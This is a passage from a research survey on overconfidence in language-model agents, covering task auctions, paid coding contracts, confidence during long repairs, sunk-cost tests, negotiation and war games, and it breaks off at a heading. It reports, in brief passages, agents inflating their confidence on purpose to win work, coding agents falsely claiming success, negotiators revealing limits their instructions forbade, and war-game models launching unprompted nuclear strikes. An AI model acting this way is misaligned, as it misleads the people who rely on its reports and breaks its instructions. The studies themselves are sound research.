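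When Chiu and colleagues tied pay to the quality of the work, the clients' average benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's own scale. Agents also tended to train more, though less consistently.

### Correcting confidence before the auction

The buyer can correct agents' forecasts if the agents can't do so themselves. *Agora*, published in July 2026, splits a question into steps and auctions each step between two models. Each model states its confidence from 0 to 1. A separate program, trained on answers to public benchmarks, converts this into an estimate of how often answers given with that confidence are right on similar tasks. The auction subtracts a penalty for cost and slowness from the estimate, and the model with the higher score wins the step.

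The raw confidence was usually too high. For one Grok model, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands) fell from 0.222 to 0.023 after the conversion. The table gives the percentage of correct or high-quality answers on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Auction on raw confidence | Auction on corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
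| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (figures in scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

On four of the five, an auction that used the models' stated confidence did worse than using one model for everything. Correcting the confidence made the auction do better than the single model in all four cases. *Agora* is therefore better evidence that overconfident bids lead to bad assignments than the 50 live tasks are.

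The size of the benefit is less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps raised the score to 70.0 without any auction. The corrected auction reached 70.7, and 71.9 only when the system received the right answers as it went along and adjusted the correction. The smallest gain was on SciCode, which *Agora* attributes to the correction being trained on competitive programming, a different kind of work. A buyer needs marked results from similar tasks, and may not have them for unusual jobs.

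The models in *Agora* also had nothing to gain from winning. An agent that benefits from being selected may inflate its confidence on purpose, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. A correction fitted to honest answers would then be wrong.

### Settling payment after the result

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) addresses that incentive through its payment rule. Each provider of a model reports its chance of producing an acceptable answer and its cost. The provider's score is the task's value times that chance, minus the cost. The provider with the highest score does the work, and the buyer evaluates the answer. If the buyer accepts it, the winner receives the task's value minus the runner-up's score. If not, the winner owes the runner-up's score.

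Suppose a task is worth $1 and costs any provider $0.10. Provider A believes it has a 93% chance of success, so its score is $0.83. Provider B correctly reports 88%, for a score of $0.78. A wins and will receive $0.22 if the buyer accepts its answer, but owe $0.78 otherwise. After costs, A expects to make $0.05.

A can't increase its payment by claiming more than 93%, because the payment depends on B's score. The only extra jobs an inflated claim could win are ones on which A expects to lose money. Chen and colleagues prove that a provider does best by reporting the score it believes, whatever its rivals report, provided their reports don't change its view of how the buyer will judge its work.

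But if A's true chance is 81%, it still wins the job and loses $0.07 on average. If the evaluation is accurate, the buyer ends up with $0.78 whether A succeeds or fails, so A bears the whole cost of its mistake. The job still goes to the wrong provider, since B's true score is higher. Rules like this one remove the reward for lying about confidence but not the effect of honest overconfidence. The simulated auctions in *MarketBench* had the same limitation, since they also settled payment after the result and Gemini still won most of the time.

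*Agora* applies its correction earlier, before anyone has won, so it can send the job to B. The two methods could be combined. Fradkin and Krishnan propose something close to this, an auction that weights each bid by how well the bidder's past forecasts have matched its results.

Repeated losses might also teach an overconfident provider to bid more carefully, or drive it out of the market. Chen and colleagues' experiments can't show whether language models would learn this, because small trained predictors supplied the odds for 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

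## Paid contracts and long tasks where failure is costly

Researchers have also tested agents that work without rivals. These experiments are relevant to competition because some record both an agent's stated odds of success and its choices, which shows how inflated odds lead to risky decisions. As with the bids for work, researchers compare an agent's stated odds with its own results.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

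In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code passed the tests. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

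The contracts came from two pools of Python tasks, 271 that all the models could solve and 193 that all of them failed. Each sequence had nine contracts, so there were 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Each model worked through all 512, so it could solve exactly half of the tasks it was offered.

An agent that accepts every contract gains $1 half the time and loses $1 half the time, so on average it earns nothing. An agent that knew which tasks it could do would accept only those and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. An agent that accepts a share h of the tasks it can do and a share f of the tasks it can't do earns an average of (h − f)/2 dollars per contract offered. Accepting half of the contracts at random also earns nothing on average, because h and f are then equal.

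All the models overestimated their chances, and their average predicted success was above 50% on both the first contract and the ninth. GPT-4.1 barely changed its predictions or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed at about zero, which means it accepted tasks it couldn't do about as often as tasks it could. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also remained highly overconfident, but by the fifth contract it was accepting contracts only about half the time, and its profit rose. Profits also rose substantially for the other Claude Sonnet models and for GPT-4.5. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

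### Earning more without knowing more

The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC, which measures how well its estimated odds of success separated the tasks it could do from those it couldn't, didn't improve.

For example, suppose an agent gives itself a 95% chance of success on 60% of the tasks it can do and 30% of the tasks it can't, and an 85% chance on the rest. If it accepts every contract, it earns nothing. If it accepts only the contracts it rates at 95%, it takes 45% of all contracts and earns (0.6 − 0.3)/2 = $0.15 per contract offered. The gain comes only from declining the contracts it rates at 85%. Its AUROC is 0.65 either way, and it still overestimates its average chance of success by nearly 40 points.

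An agent that overestimates its chances of success can still choose well if it acts only when its estimate is high enough, provided that its estimates help distinguish likely successes from likely failures.

### Sensible decisions from inflated odds

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices made sense given the odds the models stated. Each contract could gain or lose $1, so an agent that maximizes expected profit should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%. A more cautious agent might require 70% or 80%, but it should apply its cutoff consistently. The researchers grouped the decisions by how much money the model had made or lost so far, and found the cutoff that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The models were approximately rational given their stated odds, but those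 odds were too high, which made their choices worse.

An agent that overestimates its chances loses more money as the penalty for failure grows. If success paid $1 and failure cost $4 instead of $1, an agent should accept a contract only if its chance of success is above 80%. An agent that believes its chance is 85% when it is actually 60% would accept, and would lose an average of $1 per contract.

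Barkan and colleagues also used the cutoffs to measure the models' attitude to risk. An agent that is indifferent about a contract with an 80% chance of success must regard losing a dollar as four times as bad as gaining one is good, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. By this measure every model was risk-averse, though most became less so once they had lost more than $2. The cutoffs also yield utility functions, which describe how much a model values each level of wealth. Any cutoff between 0% and 100% produces a function that rises with wealth, so the rise is weak support for rationality, although Barkan and colleagues cite it as further evidence. The consistency of the cutoffs is better evidence.

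Another possible explanation for the high cutoffs is that the agents discount their own stated odds. In the invented example, the agent's 95% claims come true two thirds of the time and its 85% claims only about a third of the time. An agent that had noticed this and cared only about expected profit would also decline everything it rated at 85%, so it would look risk-averse to anyone who took its stated odds at face value. The models may also have been cautious partly because their instructions told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

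The decisions also matched the odds closely partly because the models were asked to give both in one reply, with the odds first, so they could base each decision on the number they had just written. When Pal and colleagues asked for confidence and bets separately, models often bet against their stated confidence. The contract experiment therefore shows that inflated odds can lead to bad decisions, but not that agents always consult such odds before acting.

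The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before predicting whether it could. An agent allowed to think first might choose better contracts.

### Confidence during long tasks

Barkan and colleagues then gave ten models 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A model could take up to 70 actions on each repair, such as running a command or a test, and after every action it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the models that they were judging the accuracy of the estimates, not success at the repairs.

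All ten models were overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, as the debaters had. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. When a model finished a task early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward, so finished tasks dropping out can't explain the Sonnet models' rise in overconfidence. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. Then their confidence also slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than those that didn't.

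*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, from February 2026, tested three newer models on 100 harder repairs, which required changing 107 lines of code on average. Each estimate came from a separate copy of the model doing the repair. Before the work, this copy could read the code but not run it. During the work, it read a record of the progress so far, and afterwards it read the proposed repair. The copy was therefore estimating another copy's success, and a working agent might rate its own chances differently.

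| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | Afterwards | Afterwards, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

At the start, all three models greatly overestimated their chances of success, whereas most models in *MarketBench* underestimated theirs on easier repairs. The three models' estimates fell during the work, then rose again once there was a finished repair to read. Gemini's final estimate was 55 percentage points too high, but lower than its initial 99%.

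GPT and Claude lowered their estimates without getting better at predicting which tasks they would solve. Claude's average estimate at the halfway point was only ten points too high, but its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Its confidence had dropped about as much on the tasks it would solve as on those it would fail. Only Gemini became better at telling them apart, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

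It is unclear why confidence fell during the work in the February study but rose in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. In the February study, the observing copy was told to consider whether the working agent showed signs of confusion, and it might also have mistaken unfinished work for failing work. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the model doing the work judged its own progress. Who judged the work can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Last Step Matters* (2026) collected confidence from agents as they worked and also found a fall. Halfway through long tasks, average confidence was 77% against a success rate of 31%, and by the end confidence had fallen to 65%.

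Reading a finished repair can also be misleading. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the setting's correct name would be hard to find without outside documentation. After reading the repair, the estimating copy raised this to 82% because the logic looked sound, but the repair failed. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after it, though with only 100 tasks the differences could easily be due to chance.

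### Looking for bugs

The last column of the table comes from telling the estimating copy to look for bugs before giving its odds. On one repair to a library catalogue, which failed, the ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the new information out of its output, and gave the repair 25%.

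Across all three models, the share of failed repairs given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. As with the debaters who considered why they might lose, the models may only have taken a hint to give lower numbers, but here comparing successful and failed repairs helps test that explanation. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 points on failed ones, so it became more pessimistic without getting better at spotting failures. Rescaling its ordinary estimates would have improved their calibration more.

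When looking for bugs, Gemini lowered its estimated odds of success by 5 points on tasks that succeeded and 18 on tasks that failed, and Claude lowered its estimates by 8 and 16. Larger drops on failed tasks would be expected if the models were finding real faults, but neither model's difference is statistically reliable. Looking for bugs raised the cost of each estimate from $0.23 to $0.52.

A small test with 25 tasks comes closer to competition because the models judged each other's work. On average, GPT rated its own repairs at 74% and Gemini's at 51%, while Gemini rated its own at 72% and GPT's at 91%. The researchers describe GPT as favouring itself, but both models rated GPT's repairs about 20 points higher, and GPT solved 13 percentage points more of the full set of 100 tasks. This is little evidence of overplacement, since a model can greatly overestimate its own success and still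 rank a better rival above itself.

### Newer models

Models from the second half of 2026 still overestimate their chances on hard tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. Its estimates for these averaged 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%.

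This way of choosing problems favours ones the model has overrated, much as an auction favours bidders who overrate the item. That bias can't excuse an error of 51 points, because the model had chosen the problems itself and could have allowed for it. The model also had nearly three weeks and help from parallel copies of itself, much more than the one or two sessions it had planned for.

The model's odds did rank the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 that it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. But if each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1, as in Barkan and colleagues' contracts, a model that trusted these odds would have taken all 87 and lost $69 while expecting to make about $20. Taking only those rated at 80% or more would still have lost $3, because the model settled three of nine. Being choosier earned money on the programming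 contracts partly because half of those tasks were achievable. On problems this hard, the model's ranking is useful for deciding what to try first, but trying them is profitable only if a success pays much more than a failure costs.

Even the newest models have trouble keeping track of their progress. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each attempt 100 tasks in simulated indoor scenes, such as eating some bread and then lying down. Before starting, the models generally expected near-complete success. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but at the end they still generally overestimated what they had achieved. In about half the attempts, the simulator made an action fail or undid earlier work. This may excuse some of the initial optimism, but not the final overestimates, which the models made after seeing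 the results.

The models often counted an action as progress when it had achieved nothing, and on average this made them more confident of finishing. In one attempt, the agent dropped its bread, and the model inferred from the empty hand that it had eaten the bread, even though the bread was visible on the floor. Mistakes like this could explain how confidence gradually rises during failing work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found a similar problem in coding agents that used personal apps. Among those that explicitly announced when they were done, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success.

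*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents overestimated their final scores on average. Fuller task descriptions reduced the error, but extra reasoning had almost no effect. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, training agents on the outcomes of their own attempts cut their expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. After training, letting them act only when they were confident enough gave better results than it had before. They learned to recognise tasks they would fail, but still found it hard to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

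### Continuing with a failing project

Overestimating the chance of success is one reason people keep paying for a project that is going badly. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, which is unrelated to the military escalation in simulated crises. In the 1970s, Barry Staw found that people put more money into a failing business division when they had chosen it themselves. In the closely related sunk-cost fallacy, people continue because of money they have already spent, when only future costs and benefits should matter.

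Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran four versions of Staw's experiment on one OpenAI model, o4-mini. In the version closest to the original, the model first chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research. It then learned how that division had done over five years and split another $20 million between the two. After bad results, it gave the division it had chosen an average of $4.65 million. When a predecessor had made the first choice, it gave the chosen division $5.18 million. The model therefore gave slightly less to its own failing choice, whereas people would normally give more.

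In another version, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. It supported none of the 500 proposals to reinvest in a division that had done badly, but only 5.6% of proposals to reinvest in one that had done well. It also supported 85.8% of proposals to move money away from a successful division, compared with 12.6% for a failing one. A sensible adviser would be more willing to move money away from the failing division, so it isn't clear what these rates measure.

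In the group version, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly after they had backed it. They escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one copy made the decision and the other only advised, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when they decided together as equals. Deciding as equals may have removed the check that an adviser provides, or one copy's early commitment may have influenced the other.

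Two problems give reason to doubt the size of this effect. The published table also lists the average share of the money that went to one division, Consumer Products, as 46.2% and 99.2% for the two groups, identical to their escalation rates. It lists the overall average as 48.7%, but two groups of nearly equal size would average about 73%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Barkett and colleagues also reported average dollars for the model alone but escalation rates for the pairs, so their results don't directly show how much worse a pair is than a single agent.

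In the final version, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce while paying a child's college tuition. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues treat this as strong escalation, but the model may have been playing the character well, since an executive whose wealth depends on a division has a selfish reason to fund it even without attachment to past spending.

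None of the four versions had the model estimate how likely the division was to recover. They measure behaviour, so they can't show whether the model kept investing because it overestimated the chance of success.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any of 12 conditions. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a decision model called Jev a classic sunk-cost question 2,000 times, and Jev never chose to invest. Yet mentioning earlier spending raised the probability that Jev assigned to investing by about 5 to 9 percentage points. A shift this small wouldn't change an easy decision but might change a close one.

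Xiao and Yu (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They gave agents a question to research and a record of ten earlier steps that had led nowhere. Other agents got a record of ten equally long steps unrelated to the dead end. In eight of nine models, agents given the dead-end record were less likely to switch to a more productive line of search. The rate fell by 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by 63.5 points for the much weaker Qwen3-Next.

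Telling the agents that the earlier work was their own, rather than another assistant's, made no detectable difference. It should have mattered if they had persisted to justify their past choices, as Staw suggests people do. The agents may instead have been following leads, since the dead-end record contained names they could search for next and the comparison record didn't. If so, an agent that takes over a rival's or colleague's failed work could be as likely to get stuck as one that made the mistakes itself.

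## Negotiation and failed deals

Two sides in a dispute can usually save money by settling, because fighting costs them both. They may still fail to settle if each expects to do better from the conflict than the other side thinks it will, for example if both expect to win. Economists call this mutual optimism. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites research going back to 1984 on this problem in lawsuits, and political scientists use the same reasoning to explain some wars.

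### When a settlement is possible

Suppose a claimant sues for an award of J dollars. The claimant puts its chance of winning at p, and the defendant puts the claimant's chance at q. A trial would cost the claimant c and the defendant d. If both care only about expected money, the claimant accepts no less than pJ − c and the defendant pays no more than qJ + d. A settlement that suits both exists only if the claimant's minimum is no higher than the defendant's maximum, which means

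(p − q)J ≤ c + d

The gap between the two estimates of the claimant's chance, times the award, must be no larger than the combined costs of a trial.

Suppose a claimant and a defendant dispute a $100 award, and a trial would cost each of them $10. If both sides give themselves a 70% chance of winning, the claimant will settle for no less than $60. The defendant thinks the claimant has only a 30% chance, so it will pay at most $40. The gap between their estimates is worth $40, but avoiding a trial saves only $20, so they cannot agree on a settlement. If both sides give themselves a 58% chance, the gap is worth $16, which is less than the saving. The claimant's minimum is then $48 and the defendant's maximum is $52, so any payment between those figures suits both.

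Only disagreement about the claimant's chances rules out a deal. If both sides think the claimant has a 90% chance of winning $100, they can settle for about $90, even if the true chance is 50%.

The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 100% plus the gap, so in this example they can settle if the sum is at most 120%. In the debate experiment, the closing bets of copies of the same model added up to 150% on average. Litigants that far apart would go to trial unless their combined costs were at least half the award. Human debaters' estimates for their own sides added up to about 108%, and litigants with that gap could settle if their combined costs were at least about 8% of the award.

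A failed deal doesn't prove that anyone was overconfident, though. Two well-calibrated sides with different information can disagree widely in a particular case, like the debaters with good notes who each correctly said 75%. Even when there is a deal both sides would accept, they may miss it because they hide their limits and hold out for a better price.

### Litigants who read the same file

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 49 pairs of business students negotiate over a $100,000 lawsuit about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that a judge had ruled on the same evidence. Before negotiating, each predicted the judge's award and could earn a reward for accuracy. They then exchanged sealed offers every five minutes for half an hour, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every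 five minutes without a settlement. If they never settled, the claimant received the judge's award of $30,560.

The researchers assigned the roles at random, so claimants and defendants should have made the same prediction on average. In the 26 pairs that negotiated without special instructions, the claimants predicted $21,783 more than the defendants. Neither side had private information that could explain this gap. Across all 49 pairs, the gap averaged $6,562 in the 39 that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that didn't.

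A large gap might result from stubbornness rather than cause deals to fail, so Babcock and colleagues tried to shrink it. They warned the other 23 pairs that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked each student to list some. The gap fell to $4,676, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%, and average legal costs fell by about half. The students may have taken the warning as a hint to change their predictions, but in earlier experiments, telling disputants about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponent and thought themselves immune. Listing specific weaknesses seems to have reduced the gap. The debating models' confidence also rose less when they had to consider why their opponent might win.

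The settlement condition suggests that inflated predictions don't fully explain the failed deals. A pair that never settled owed $60,000 in combined fees, so at the first exchange of offers, two students whose predictions differed by $41,800 could still find a payment that both preferred to waiting for the judge. By the third exchange, settling would save only $40,000 in fees, and no such payment existed. A typical failed pair had probably missed two chances to settle before the possible savings fell below the gap between its predictions.

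Negotiators may turn down a profitable settlement because it seems unfair. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews evidence that people's judgments of fairness favour their own side, and that this bias comes from evaluating information selectively. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that the more biased two negotiators were about what was fair, the longer their costly strikes lasted.

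### Confidence when the prize is shrinking

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute Versus Relative Success*, changed negotiators' confidence directly. They matched 298 participants into pairs of similar ability, and each pair earned a joint prize by answering quiz questions. Each participant then privately saw a coloured ball that indicated, with 75% accuracy, whether they had outscored their partner. The pair then had to decide who would get 70% of the prize and who would get 30%. If both claimed the larger share, they had three minutes to argue, after which the prize shrank to nothing over 30 seconds.

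| Feedback | Average payoff, as a share of the original prize | Share of the prize lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 27% each | 46% |
| One good, one bad | 44% with good feedback, 36% with bad | 20% |
| Both bad | 39% each | 22% |

Good feedback raised a participant's average payoff from 39% to 44% if the partner had bad feedback, but lowered it from 36% to 27% if the partner had good feedback. Soldà and colleagues estimate that each 10-point rise in the pair's combined confidence destroyed about 4% of the original prize. Part of the loss came from pairs that never agreed, but confident pairs that did agree also took longer and lost more.

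These participants were estimating whether they had outscored their partner, not their chance of getting the larger share, and no rule gave the better performer more money. More confident participants were more likely to write that they deserved the larger share or wouldn't back down. But confidence had the same effect on payoffs after Soldà and colleagues controlled for these messages, so the messages don't explain the effect. Participants with good feedback also had good reason to be confident, because the feedback was usually right. This means two people can lose nearly half of what they are dividing even when both reason correctly from their private evidence.

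Participants who were more confident than their partner also got a larger share of what remained. Soldà and colleagues suggest this is why overconfidence persists in people, who often care about beating a rival as well as how much they earn.

### Language models usually reach a deal

In most negotiation experiments, few deals fail. We would expect many failures if language model agents were as optimistic in negotiations as they are in debates and acted on that optimism.

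In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over supply contracts. The same model played both buyer and seller, who had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, but a profitable contract always existed. The models agreed in 98.9% of 2,160 negotiations. Nearly all of the 24 failures came from the three weakest models, and the three strongest always reached a deal.

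Liang and Xu compared these results with an equilibrium in which both sides bargain rationally given what they know. Rational bargainers would agree after 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98. The prompts gave each side a discount factor, which reduced the value of a deal with every round. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a deal in the third round is worth 81% as much as the same deal in the first. The models' contracts captured 95.4% of the possible profit before discounting. After discounting, they captured 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for rational bargainers.

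Agents that overestimated what they could get would cause this kind of delay by holding out for a better offer. Liang and Xu think the models were instead searching for a good contract by trial and error, which fits the results better. The strongest models took the most rounds (3.25, compared with 2.75 for the weakest), and their contracts captured more of the undiscounted profit (98.9%, compared with 91.0%). The models also settled sooner when the buyer's discount factor penalized delay more heavily, though not soon enough. The discounts are hypothetical, because a round between two models takes seconds.

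The weakest models' more serious error was agreeing to bad deals. In 19.2% of their negotiations, they accepted a contract that lost money for one side, which almost never happened with the stronger models. Too much ambition doesn't explain these losses, because the losing agent could have walked away with nothing instead.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly high agreement rates when 13 models haggled over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. Twelve of the models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, closed more than 93% of possible deals, but GPT-4o-mini closed only 52%. The twelve differed much more in the price they got. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the available gains, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro captured 52% despite closing 99.9% of its deals.

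### Cautious offers and early concessions

High agreement rates can come from asking for too little. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built program in a trading game. In each game, three players of the same kind took turns proposing swaps of coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to each player.

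The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have gained them little or lost them money. Other copies usually accepted these offers. People proposed more evenly balanced swaps and were refused more often. In the version with three colours of chip, GPT-4o still captured about as much of the possible gains as people did, 62% compared with 59%. The program proposed swaps that strongly favoured itself and was often refused, but it captured the most, between 74% and 80% depending on the version.

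Frequent refusals don't show that a negotiator overestimates its chances. The program chose each offer by weighing what it would gain against how likely the others were to accept. An offer that gains $4 and has a 40% chance of acceptance is worth $1.60 on average, while one that gains $1 and has a 95% chance is worth $0.95. A negotiator that judges both chances correctly will make the first offer and fail most of the time. The models may have made generous offers because they underestimated how often a tougher offer would succeed, or equally because they had learned to be agreeable. Qian and colleagues measured only the models' behaviour, which fits either explanation. Both models date from 2024, and the program had an advantage because its partners accepted any profitable swap.

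*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found early concessions in simulated house sales. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between. When copies of GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini negotiated with each other, the typical price was $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Several models playing the seller revealed their minimum early, although their instructions forbade it.

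In another part of the experiment, the researchers varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. These changes had little effect on the models' behavior. GPT-4.1 sellers in a weak position still opened at $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. Because the models opened with extreme prices whether their position was strong or weak, we can't infer from those prices whether they were overconfident.

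Shah, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small OpenAI models. In the supply-chain and price-haggling experiments, which covered a wider range of models, better models clearly negotiated better.

Negotiations broke down more often in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), in which copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In the main experiment, 12% to 22% of negotiations ended without a deal, depending on whether each agent received a list of the other side's priorities. The rate was highest when only the seller had the list. When the agents reached a deal, informed sellers did slightly worse than uninformed ones, and their buyers did better.

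The agents understood the lists, and their written reasoning usually identified what the other side wanted. But sellers used this knowledge mainly to accommodate the buyer and asked for little in return. The final price followed the first price anyone proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Agents in games show the same gap between beliefs and actions.

Requiring agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer didn't help either. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. This could be chance, since each group had 100 negotiations and the same uninformed set-up failed 13% of the time in one experiment and 5% in the other.

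### Inflated expectations or weak bargaining?

When language models fail to reach a deal, the evidence points mostly to weak bargaining. In the car sales, each agent's walk-away point was the worst contract within its permitted range, and the two sides' ranges overlapped on every term. Some contract was therefore always better for both than no deal, and there was no trial or other contest that an agent could be optimistic about winning. An agent could still have held out because it expected the other side to give in, but the researchers didn't measure that expectation.

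GPT-4o-mini's many failures in the price haggling are more informative, because Zhang and colleagues tested whether better beliefs about the other side would help. In some runs they told the models the simulated counterpart's price limit, urgency and bargaining style. This narrowed the gap between GPT-4o-mini's earnings and those of a near-optimal program by only about 2%, so misjudging the other side can't have been its main problem. A simple rule that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer closed 99.9% of possible deals and earned about twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

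Stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 gained much more from knowing the counterpart's true situation. Since they already closed nearly all their deals, the information mainly helped them get a better price.

Ambitious demands don't necessarily cause breakdowns either. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model, with the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement, opened with extreme prices and then conceded gradually. The model that conceded most readily as a buyer had the smallest share and the lowest rate. The models differ in many other ways, so the opening prices may not have caused the success. But the top model's high rate of agreement suggests that extreme openings don't usually reflect expectations too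 high to allow a deal.

No published study appears to have asked language model negotiators to predict their own outcome, either before or during a negotiation, so none of this shows that the models' expectations were accurate. *TERMS-Bench* comes closest, but the beliefs it had models report in every round were about the counterpart's situation, not their own chance of success. For all the leading models, these beliefs either didn't become more accurate over ten rounds or became less accurate. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) told agents in group negotiations to consider privately how much of what they wanted was "realistically winnable", but its prompt didn't require a number.

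There is also little evidence on whether models have the bias that Babcock and colleagues found in people. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models divided resources among several people while playing one of them. Some divisions favoured the model's own character and others sacrificed its interests.

The lawsuit experiment would be easy to repeat with language models. Two copies of a model would read the same file, take opposite sides at random, and each predict the judge's award before negotiating. If the assigned side didn't bias them, their predictions should match on average, whatever the judge decides. Comparing the gap between each pair's predictions with the remaining legal costs would then help show whether deals fail because of inflated expectations or bad bargaining. If pairs failed to settle only when the gap was larger than the costs, inflated expectations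 would be the likely cause. If they also failed when the gap was small, they would be bargaining badly. If they settled despite a large gap, which they might, given the models' high agreement rates, they would not be acting on their stated expectations.

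## Simulated nuclear crises

War games between language models should be a good place to look for mutual optimism, but the best-known ones recorded the models' actions without having them estimate their chances of winning.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each govern a fictional country for 14 simulated days. They scored every action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models they tested had positive average scores from the start. This doesn't mean that most actions were hostile, because one act of military posturing scores 4, which cancels out two acts of de-escalation. In a scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average more than doubled during the simulation. About 0.2% of its actions were nuclear strikes, while GPT-4 and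 Claude 2 never launched one.

Rivera and colleagues' main results concern the models' actions and written reasoning, and include no estimate of anyone's chance of victory. Prasad and Nguyen nevertheless later cite them for the claim that overconfident models may keep attacking because they think their chances of victory outweigh their losses. One GPT-3.5 agent justified a full nuclear attack as a way to remove a rival's new nuclear weapons, which could reflect fear as easily as confidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the experiment only as evidence of escalation. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, in which models took catastrophic actions without being instructed to, and extra reasoning didn't help.

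### Payne's tournament

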